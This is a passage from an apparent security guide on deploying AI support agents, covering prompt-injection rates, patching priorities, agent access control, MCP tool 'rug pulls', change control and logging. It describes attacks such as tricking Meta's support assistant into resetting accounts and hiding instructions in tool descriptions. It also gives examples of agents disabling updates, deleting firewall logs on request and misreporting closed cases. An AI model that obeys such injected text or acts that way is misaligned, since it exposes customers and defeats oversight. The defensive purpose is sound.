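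Suppose a trick gets another customer's address out of the model in 2% of attempts, and retraining cuts this to 0.1%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker would need about 35 attempts for an even chance of success before the retraining and about 690 afterwards. That is a real improvement, especially if the retailer limits how many messages one sender can submit, but an attacker with a script and many email accounts could still send 690 messages. No update has fully eliminated prompt injection.

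Low failure rates are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tester who runs the attack 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, and the result would apply only to the wordings of the attack that were tested.

### Version pinning and regression testing

A provider can replace a hosted model without changing the name that customers use to call it. The new version may be better on average and still break a customer's system. For example, the retailer's program might look for a case number after the words "Case number:" in the model's output. If the new version writes "your case (#4471)" instead, the program can't find the number and the ticket stays open. The retailer may not learn of the problem until a shopper complains, because it ran its earlier tests on the old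 version.

Version pinning prevents this kind of surprise. The retailer's program requests a particular release, such as the 14 September one listed in its inventory, instead of the newest one. The retailer then decides when to switch. Pinning works only if the provider offers fixed versions and leaves them unchanged. It may also cover only the weights, so the provider can still change the filters or the serving software. A firm that runs downloaded weights on its own servers has full control over the version, but nobody will update the model for it.

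A pinned model misses improvements in later versions, including training against new attacks. Providers also retire old versions, so the retailer can postpone a change but must eventually test a replacement, possibly at a bad time such as the weeks before Christmas. A sensible arrangement is to pin the model, test each new release soon after it comes out, and keep the old version available so the retailer can switch back quickly.

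The retailer should be much more reluctant to pin ordinary software for long. A server still running MLflow 3.14 has a published flaw that attackers already know how to exploit.

Regression testing means running the same tests on the old and new versions and looking for anything that got worse. The retailer could collect 400 past customer messages, remove the personal details and write down what the agent should do with each. The set would include both ordinary requests, such as help with a late delivery, and attacks, such as the kettle message. The tests should cover the agent's actions as well as its text, because the agent could write a polite reply and still close the wrong case.

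A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a small change in the results may not mean much. If the old version passes 388 of the 400 tests and the new one passes 380, the difference could easily be chance. Running each message five times gives a more reliable comparison. An engineer can then read the cases that changed, since one new failure that exposes a customer's address matters more than ten clumsy apologies.

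Those 2,000 runs are likely to be cheap. Most of the expense is staff time, because someone has to write the expected results, judge replies that a program can't mark, and add new cases when the returns policy changes. The retailer should also run the same tests after changing its own instructions, since a line added to stop one attack can affect everything else the agent does.

### How many flaws there are, and how many attackers use

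Organisations have to patch flaws in AI software alongside a very large number of flaws in other software. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, already double the 48,150 it had for all of 2025, with six weeks of the year left. Serious flaws have also increased. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, around 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

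VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise in reported vulnerabilities to people searching code with AI. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that the organisations that issue CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs and that many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Many of these flaws had been there for years, so a higher count doesn't mean that software has become worse.

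Attackers exploit only a small share of software flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and describes it as stable, although CIO Dive reported an earlier VulnCheck figure of less than 1% for 2025. Even if the share is stable, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total doubles.

Counts of exploited flaws show different rates of growth. CISA's list of exploited flaws gained 324 entries in 2026 up to 27 November, against 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The Next Web reported a flatter trend for quick attacks, with roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. These counts miss undetected attacks, but they suggest that exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure, and that a firm that treats every new flaw as an emergency will spend most of its effort on flaws that attackers ignore.

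### The backlog of fixes

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them, at least in open-source software. The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, which the AI developer Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws had 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

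Those were only the findings that had been reported. There were 37,966 candidates in total, most of which no person had reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates but marked only 15 more flaws as fixed.

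Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck analysis, calls this "a staggering failure". That judgement is somewhat too harsh, because the ledger's 217 fixes are an undercount. Garrity himself found 442 published CVEs that Anthropic had discovered, about twice the ledger's number. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of its open-source findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is still only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

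Sources also disagree about how many of the findings are real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they examined, or 94.2%. Garrity doubts that rate, partly because the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

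The number of duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in under two months, may be the most worrying figure in the ledger. A duplicate often means that someone else found the same flaw independently, and an attacker could do so too. Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the maintainer and wait a set time before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that wait from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, links the change to the growing chance of rediscovery. Shorter waits put pressure on slow maintainers, but an unpaid volunteer may not finish a fix in 30 days, and publication would then inform attackers before the flaw is patched.

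Large vendors employ staff to write fixes, and Microsoft releases a batch every month. Its customers then have to test and install the updates before attackers work out what changed.

### Choosing what to fix first

Suppose a firm has 1,000 unpatched flaws and can fix 200 a month. At VulnCheck's rate, attackers will exploit 14 of the 1,000, but the firm does not know in advance which ones.

If it fixes them in random order, it should expect to fix a fifth of the 14, or 2.8, in the first month. That would leave about 11 open, and it would need five months to be sure of fixing all 14.

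The firm could instead start with the flaws that have the highest severity scores. Suppose 400 flaws have a high or critical score, including 12 of the 14. The firm can fix half of the 400 in the first month, so it should expect to fix six of the 12. Or it could start with a list of flaws that attackers are already using. If ten of the 14 are on the list, the firm can fix those ten on the first day and spend the rest of the month on others.

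| Order of work | Exploited flaws fixed in the first month | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Highest severity first | 6 | 8 |
| Known exploitation first, then random | 10.8 | 3.2 |

The severity and list figures depend on the invented assumptions, but the list would still have an advantage if it were incomplete. If it had only five of the 14, the firm would still expect to fix almost seven in the first month. The example is optimistic in assuming that no new flaws arrive. If more than 200 arrive each month, a firm that works in random order never catches up.

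*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues for ranking flaws by exploitation, exposure and business impact instead of relying on severity scores. CISA took a similar approach in a directive to US federal agencies on 10 June 2026. The directive ranks flaws by whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total or partial control. CISA also tells agencies to defer work on lower-risk flaws, which many security teams find hard to do without official permission.

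According to the security company Tenable, the 16 possible combinations of answers lead to five tiers of deadlines. If attackers are known to exploit a flaw and it gives them total control, agencies have three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE, but each agency has to work out for itself which of its systems are exposed, which requires an accurate inventory.

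The MLflow flaw shows a weakness in this method. CISA rated its technical impact as partial, which fits the two-week deadline. But an attacker who obtains cloud credentials can use them wherever they work, so the damage depends on what the server's account can access. The retailer should move a flaw up its list if the affected program holds credentials with broad access, even when the official rating is moderate.

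Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, and recorded more than 1,000 attacks on them in 23 days. The first came within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Baines (2026) points out in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that none of the eight flaws the attackers used was on CISA's list. VulnCheck's rival list did include them, so the company has an interest in drawing attention to the gap, but its list is free and a firm can easily check both.

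### Attacks that come before the patch

Ranking patches does not help with flaws that have no patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA's directive does not deal with such flaws. Attackers often use these flaws, known as zero-days. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents used one in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, to gain full control of a server.

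The most cited figure for this problem comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning attacks begin on average a week before the patch comes out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Fast patching may seem pointless if attackers are already inside when the fix arrives.

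The average does not support that conclusion. It covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. If attackers exploit nine of ten flaws five days after the patch and the tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, yet a firm that patches within four days would be in time for nine of the ten.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws that the company first saw attackers exploit in 2025. Attackers exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Defenders had at least some warning for the other 71%. Patching also helps after a zero-day attack, because other attackers follow the first. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the July 2025 patch, and three more exploited it afterward.

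For the remaining cases, a firm needs defences that work against flaws it doesn't know about. It can take systems off the public internet, require a login, isolate them so that an intruder on one server cannot reach the next, and monitor them for unusual activity. The retailer could have protected its MLflow server from outsiders in July by switching on the login or making the server reachable only from the office network. It could also have given the server's cloud account access only to test results, which would have made any stolen keys far less useful.

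Monitoring detects intruders more slowly than vendors advertise. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Kutscher therefore advises firms to keep logs for well over the usual 90 days.

These measures suit an experiment tracker better than a support agent, because the retailer cannot take its support address off the internet.

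## Access control for models and agents

Anyone can write to the retailer's support address, so the retailer has to assume that some messages will fool the model. The retailer can limit the damage by controlling which records the agent can read, which tools it can call, and how the programs behind those tools check each request.

### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation decides whether that person or program may do what it asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because they fail differently. An agent can present a valid token and still have no right to carry out a particular request.

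*AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) describes two authentication flaws that a security researcher found in CreditNirvana, an Indian debt-collection platform. Neither flaw involved the AI model. The web page of the platform's AI call centre contained a secret key that gave access to 315,000 call recordings. The main platform accepted whatever username the browser sent and never checked the login token, which exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports. One of the flaws could also have let an attacker run the platform's agents, according to Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts*. The company fixed both flaws on 2 June 2026, the day it learned of them.

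For staff who use an AI tool, authentication means the company login with a second factor. Authorisation is harder, because many workplace assistants search company files on the employee's behalf. Under least privilege, the assistant should find only what that employee can already open. As an example of excessive access, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

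An agent that acts for a user has its own identity, separate from the user's. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, requires that such an agent be able to do only what its user is permitted to do. An agent that starts on a schedule has no user's permissions to limit it, so its own permissions have to be narrow. If the retailer ran a nightly agent to close abandoned cases, that agent should be allowed to close cases but not to read addresses.

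A developer should grant separate permissions for using a model, copying its weights and replacing them. Almost everyone needs only the first. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's filters, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Someone who replaces the weights can change the model's behaviour for every customer. The developer should therefore let the serving software read the weights, prevent staff from downloading them and require a second person to approve any replacement.

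The retailer has no access to its main model's weights, but it may store smaller models. Keeping a public model's weights secret matters little, but an intruder could still replace the file. If the retailer trained a model further on old tickets, the model might reproduce customers' details, so the retailer should protect its weights as carefully as the tickets.

### The confused deputy problem

A program with wide rights can be induced to use them for someone who lacks them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after an incident that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, recounts from the time-sharing company Tymshare, whose customers ran programs on its computers:

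1. Tymshare gave its compiler, the program that translates customers' code, permission to write in a system folder, so that it could record usage statistics there.
2. The same folder held the company's billing file.
3. The compiler let each customer name a file for debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could.
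5. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

Every component did what its programmers intended. The compiler had one set of rights from Tymshare and another from the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

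*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent uses its own permissions to open a resource for a user who isn't permitted to access it. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer.

The retailer's agent could fail this way without any hidden instructions. A customer could ask which address the shop has for a neighbour. If the database checks only the agent's account, and that account can read every record, it will return the address.

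Attackers exploited a similar weakness at Meta in spring 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker connects from near the target's home town, requests an Instagram password reset and asks Meta's AI support assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses it to reset the password. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected. The campaign lasted nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts*, and Meta then disabled the chatbot.

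Meta told regulators that the tool "functioned as intended". In its letter, quoted by Devitt (2026) in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*, the company blamed a bug in separate code that failed to compare the new email address with the one on the account. This doesn't excuse Meta, but it helps identify the right fix, because a working comparison would have been a much stronger remedy than a better-behaved chatbot. The attackers said their method failed on accounts with a second login factor.

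### Why a prompt cannot enforce access

Instructing an agent never to give one customer's details to another would usually work, but an attacker's message can override the instruction. The instruction also does not limit which records the agent's database key can access.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for Britain's NCSC, argues that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own commands and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents. Because models lack such a fix, David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends safeguards in ordinary code. One simple rule is that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, so an agent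 reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's rights.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a payments toolkit from Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are allowed. Developers can add a check themselves. Without one, an agent permitted to use "update payout account" can enter an attacker's account as well as the merchant's.

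Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a mock merchant. LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, refused the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had approved in advance. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that could read why each call was refused.

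Those are small tests of the author's own product. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple comparison failed to catch. Checks in ordinary code can have bugs too, but a programmer can find and fix them permanently.

ScopeGate checks tool calls but not the agent's replies. If the retailer's agent has read a neighbour's address, ScopeGate won't keep the address out of an email. The retailer has to stop the agent from reading it in the first place.

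*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two more elaborate defences that researchers have built, CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL derives a plan from the trusted user's request and confines the agent to that plan. FIDES labels data by confidentiality and controls where it can go. CaMeL would help if an attacker had tampered with the returns policy, but it would help less against a hostile customer, because it would derive the plan from that customer's message.

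### Limiting an agent to the overlap

An agent's effective access should be the overlap of three things: what the organisation has granted the agent, what the user is allowed to do, and what the current task requires.

*effective access = agent's grant ∩ user's rights ∩ task's scope*

Leaving out any of the three can make the access too wide. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an engineer who is allowed to delete production systems. An agent limited only by the engineer's rights could delete them too, even if its job is routine cleanup.

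Suppose the retailer has 200,000 customer records and has given the agent permission to look up any of them. A regional support employee can open 50,000 of them. The task is to trace one customer's parcel.

| Who is asking | Agent's grant | User's rights | Task's scope | Records the agent can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, signed in | 200,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The regional employee, working on the customer's case | 200,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 1 |
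| The same employee, with no task limit | 200,000 | 50,000 | No limit | 50,000 |
| Someone who has not signed in | 200,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anyone, if the database checks only the agent's grant | 200,000 | Not checked | Not checked | 200,000 |

Suppose an attacker with an ordinary customer account gets ten malicious instructions past the model. If the agent can read every record and looks up one customer per instruction, the attacker obtains ten customers' details. If the look-up tool also accepts broad searches, a single instruction could return all 200,000 records. If the database instead limits the agent to the signed-in customer's record, all ten instructions return the attacker's own record. To read anyone else's, the attacker would have to steal that person's login.

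For this to work, the customer number has to come from the login session and never from the model. The simplest design is a look-up tool with no field for a customer number. The retailer's server adds the number from the session, so the model can't supply a wrong one. This implements the CIS requirement for an access check on every tool call.

Email needs stricter treatment because attackers can forge a sender's address. The agent could answer general questions about returns by email but send a sign-in link before looking up an order. The retailer must apply the same limit to old tickets because they are full of other customers' names and addresses, and restricting only the database would leave that information exposed.

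The overlap limits what each request can access, but not how much all the requests can access in total. An attacker who takes over the employee's account could open one case after another and read a new record each time. Surapani and colleagues list limiting accumulated access among the main unsolved problems. A daily cap is a crude solution. With a cap of 400 look-ups a day, the attacker would need 125 days to read all 50,000 records, but the employee might also reach the cap during the Christmas rush.

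### Identities, credentials, tools and approvals

To apply the overlap rule, the database must be able to identify the agent making a request and the user it is acting for. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, explains how to do this with login systems that firms already have. The coalition is an industry group whose contributors include Google, Amazon and IBM. It recommends giving every agent a separate identity and using tokens that name both the agent and the user. If an agent passes work to another agent, the second should never get wider rights than the first.

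When agents share an account, it is hard to tell which one did something, and blocking one means blocking all of them. Microsoft adapts the account rules in the CIS Controls to agents, so a list of accounts becomes a registry of agent identities, and disabling a dormant account becomes suspending an agent. Separate identities are not enough if one agent can alter another. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that on Google's AI platform, one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

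Short-lived credentials are less useful to an attacker who steals them. If the retailer's database key is valid for a year and opens every record, a thief could have months to use it, whereas a token that expires after five minutes and opens one customer's record is of little use. The coalition recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens that let an agent act for a user. The agent's software requests a token for each task, and the long-lived secret stays in a separate program that the model cannot read.

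An incident in November 2026 shows why that separation matters. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. It would have had much less to leak if it had been able to reach only an expiring token. Short token lifetimes do not help against an attacker who controls the agent while it is working, because the agent can keep requesting new tokens.

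A list of permitted tools removes whole categories of action. The retailer's agent has no reason to delete customer records, so it should have no tool that can. For the tools that remain, the server should also check the values in each call. In the coalition's example, a payment system accepts a request from an invoice-paying agent only if the agent is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70. The retailer could similarly let its agent close a case only if the case belongs to the signed-in customer.

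Some of an agent's actions should require a person's approval. The Australian guidance recommends that system designers or operators decide which ones, because an agent that makes this decision can be persuaded not to ask. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that the approval request describe the action's actual effect, such as which email will go to whom with which attachment, instead of asking "continue?"

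Publishing by agents is a good candidate for human approval. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that agents had posted more than 13,000 screenshots to public code repositories, some of them showing customer records. A reviewer who saw a screenshot and a label marking its destination as public would have had a chance to block the post.

Approving every action an agent takes requires a lot of time. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, reviewers need almost 17 hours a day, and they will soon start clicking "yes" without reading. If only high-impact actions such as address changes need approval, and there are 40 of them a day, the work takes 20 minutes and the reviewer can think about each one.

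### MCP and tools that change after approval

MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to new tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories. A growing share of these tools take actions.

The MCP standard leaves most access control to the people who use it. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the specification acknowledges the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety. The NSA found weak access controls, poor approval procedures, gaps in token handling and limited audit logs. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) still treats authentication and authorisation as necessary, but warns that established defences do not adequately address MCP's new risks. For example, a login can confirm that the retailer is connected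 to its ticketing vendor's server, but not that the server's tools still do what they did last month.

A "rug pull" exploits that gap. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for safer tool definitions, gives an invented example:

1. A user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0", which changes the picture on the screen.
2. The supplier alters the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them.
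3. The supplier keeps the name and version number the same.
4. The user's software notices no new version and does not ask for approval again.

Under the proposed remedy, suppliers would sign each tool's full definition, including its permissions, and give it a version number that cannot be reused. Any functional change would then need a new signature and fresh authorisation, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security. Some products are designed for convenience instead. TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* reports that in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, changes to the tools on a connected server reach the agent automatically.

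The retailer can protect itself without waiting for suppliers to sign anything. Its daily check of the ticketing tools should compare a hash of each tool's full definition, because a list of names would miss the wallpaper trick. If a definition changes, the agent should lose access to the tool until an engineer reapproves it.

This also catches attacks in the tool's definition. An agent's software gives tool descriptions to the model as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and they recommend plain, standard wording.

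A hash of the definition cannot reveal a change in the vendor's own code if the definition stays the same. The retailer's best protection against such changes is to give the ticketing server a token that works only for tickets and to send it only the customer data each ticket needs.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The six agencies that wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of their five countries. Their guidance, which the Australian agency published in May 2026, groups the risks of agents into five categories:

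- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, and then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
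- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. One agent's invented answer can become another agent's input, and the error spreads.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can work out which of them caused a mistake.

Access control most directly addresses privilege and design risks. It also limits the harm from bad behaviour. For example, an agent without permission to change update settings cannot turn updates off. It does less for structural and accountability risks, because the result can be wrong even when every agent in a chain stays within its permissions.

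The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This is sound advice for almost any program, and the retailer can follow it at modest cost. The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is harder to follow, because it would rule out much of what organisations already do with agents.

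### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

Many organisations had gone beyond that limit by late 2026. The NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, released its advice on MCP three weeks after the US copy appeared. *NSA releases security design considerations for AI-driven automation*, in Intelligence Community News, notes that firms in finance, law and other fields were using MCP, including for sensitive tasks. Microsoft offers a server through which agents can create, change and delete records in its finance software, subject to the user's role. In a Cloud Security Alliance study cited by TechInformed, 43% of organisations said more than half of their employees regularly used agents. That figure does not measure how sensitive the work was, but it is unlikely that all of it was low-risk.

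One reason for the agencies' advice is that nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore a malicious instruction. David C likewise concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. Another reason, shown by the Meta case, is that firms also make mistakes in the checks around the model. Password recovery is a sensitive task, so a firm following the advice would not have given it to a chatbot.

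On the other hand, an agent's risk depends largely on what it can access, while "low-risk" describes its task. An agent that answers questions about parcels can still expose the records of 200,000 people if its key gives access to all of them. Human staff are not automatically a safe alternative, since attackers trick them into resetting passwords too. A strict ban might also lead people to use agents in secret. In the same Cloud Security Alliance study, 54% of organisations reported having between one and 100 unapproved agents.

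The guidance is less strict than its headline advice. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never attempted any. It also describes how organisations can give agents little access at first and expand it as testing justifies it. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further and accepts agents that handle personal data or money, provided they have short-lived identities, continuous checks and human oversight.

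The gradual approach suits the retailer better, even though customers' addresses are sensitive and a literal reading would forbid its agent. The retailer could first let the agent answer questions about the returns policy, then let it read the orders of one signed-in customer. It should leave changes of delivery address to staff for longer, because one mistake could send a parcel to a thief.

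## Secure configuration, logging and recovery

Every tool the retailer adds to its agent brings settings that someone can get wrong and actions that someone may have to undo. Secure configuration prevents some of these mistakes. For the rest, the retailer needs logs of what the agent did and a way to restore a version that worked.

### Safe defaults and services open to the internet

Secure configuration means setting up software to be safe before anyone uses it, for example by changing default passwords and turning off unneeded features. Some AI software has default settings that suit an engineer testing it on a laptop but are dangerous on a server that anyone can reach. MLflow, for example, requires no login by default.

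The retailer can check for this in an afternoon. An engineer connects from outside the office network and tries to open each service in the inventory without logging in. The experiment tracker and the index (the searchable copy of the returns policy and old tickets that the agent's software draws on) should both block the attempt. Anyone who finds an open index can copy every document in it, and anyone who finds an open model server can run the model at the owner's expense.

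A login gives little protection if its credentials are public. In May 2026, someone uploaded CISA's credentials and code to a public repository on a contractor's personal GitHub account, according to SC Media's *Incident Response*. One leak can't show how common the problem is, but a search limited to CISA's official accounts would have missed it. A firm should therefore search public sites as well as its own repositories for exposed credentials. It should replace any it finds, because deleting the file doesn't remove copies.

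Agents are another reason to fix weak settings. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. An agent looking for a way to finish its task may quickly open an unlocked folder on an internal server that staff have overlooked for years. The agencies therefore want agents to reach only a strict list of network addresses, through a monitored gateway. The retailer's list would include only the platform provider, the database, the ticketing server, and the email and chat services.

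Safe settings also cover what happens when something breaks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want an agent to stop and pass the problem to a person when a situation is uncertain. If the order look-up fails, for instance, the retailer's agent should hand the case to support staff instead of guessing where the parcel is. The drawback is that every outage creates extra work for staff.

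### Change control for prompts, filters and documents

Programmers rarely put new code into use without a second person reading it. Changing a sentence in an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour just as much, but it doesn't feel like programming, and many firms let one person do it alone in a text box. CIS lists change control for prompts and guardrails (filters and similar limits) among the areas where AI needs explicit controls of its own.

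For the retailer, a change to the standing instructions could go through these steps:

1. An engineer proposes the new wording in the code repository.
2. A colleague reads it.
3. A program runs the regression tests on the old and new versions.
4. The engineer releases the change and records the time and version number.

The returns policy is harder to control because someone in marketing can edit the web page without telling an engineer. The retailer could let marketing publish changes at any time but copy the page into the agent's index only after a check. The agent's copy might then differ from the website for a few hours, which is awkward but easier to fix than a wrong policy applied to hundreds of orders.

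To allow a faster response in emergencies, one engineer should be able to restrict the agent at any hour without a second person's approval. Any change that gives the agent more freedom should still require that approval. The retailer does not control the provider's filters, so it could run 20 of its 400 test messages every morning to detect large, unannounced changes.

Small changes can also create many combinations. Three versions of the instructions, four of the returns policy and two of the model in one month make 24 possible combinations, and the retailer will have tested only a few. It should give each tested combination a release number and record that number in every log entry. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends cryptographic checks on an agent's task definitions. The retailer could add its standing instructions to the daily hash check it runs on its tools, which would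 reveal any change that bypassed the procedure.

### What to log, and who holds it

An ordinary web server's log might show that an account opened a record at 10:14. If an AI agent opened the record, an investigator also needs to know who made the request, what text the model was given, and whether a person intervened.

| Record | In the retailer's case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's account, and the customer or employee it was acting for | Retailer |
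| Session and release | A conversation number and the release number of the agent | Retailer |
| Text that went into the model | The customer's messages; which version of the returns policy the software added | Platform provider for the conversation; retailer for the policy version |
| Tool calls | The tool, the values in the call, the time, the result, and whether the server allowed it | Retailer; the ticketing vendor has its own record |
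| Human decisions | Who approved, refused or reversed an action | Retailer |
| Changes to access and settings | Who gave the agent a new tool, and when | Retailer; platform provider for its own filters |

Logs often record only the agent's account, which makes it hard to spot an attacker working through the agent. In the Australian guidance's example of a compromised purchasing agent, the contract changes and payments appear in the audit log under a trusted name, so they look legitimate and nobody investigates for some time. A log that also recorded the person behind each request and the message that started it would give an investigator more to check.

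Several companies hold the records, so an investigator has to combine them. The retailer can make this easier by sending the same conversation number to every tool. Before signing a contract, it should also ask how long the platform provider keeps conversations and whether they can be exported.

An agent should not be able to edit its own log. The Australian guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. The program that runs the agent can write the log entries instead.

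An agent's description of its work is also no substitute for a log. The agent can send a customer a message that a case is closed even though the ticketing tool returned an error. The agencies suggest using several independent monitoring systems and comparing the agent's reports with the system's records.

### How long to keep logs

Kutscher's advice to keep logs well beyond 90 days suits agents too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs can become very large because they include long chains of reasoning and much repeated text. That is a problem for a company running thousands of agents, but it is unlikely to be one for the retailer. If the retailer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each tool-call record is 2 kilobytes, a year of records comes to about 1.5 gigabytes. Saving the full text of every prompt, at 40 kilobytes each, would take about 29 gigabytes, which is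 less than a typical phone can store.

Privacy is the stronger reason to delete logs. Customers may mention illnesses, divorces or unpaid bills when they explain why a parcel matters. If the retailer keeps every message, an intruder has another place to find the personal data it is trying to protect. Many countries also limit by law how long a firm may keep such data.

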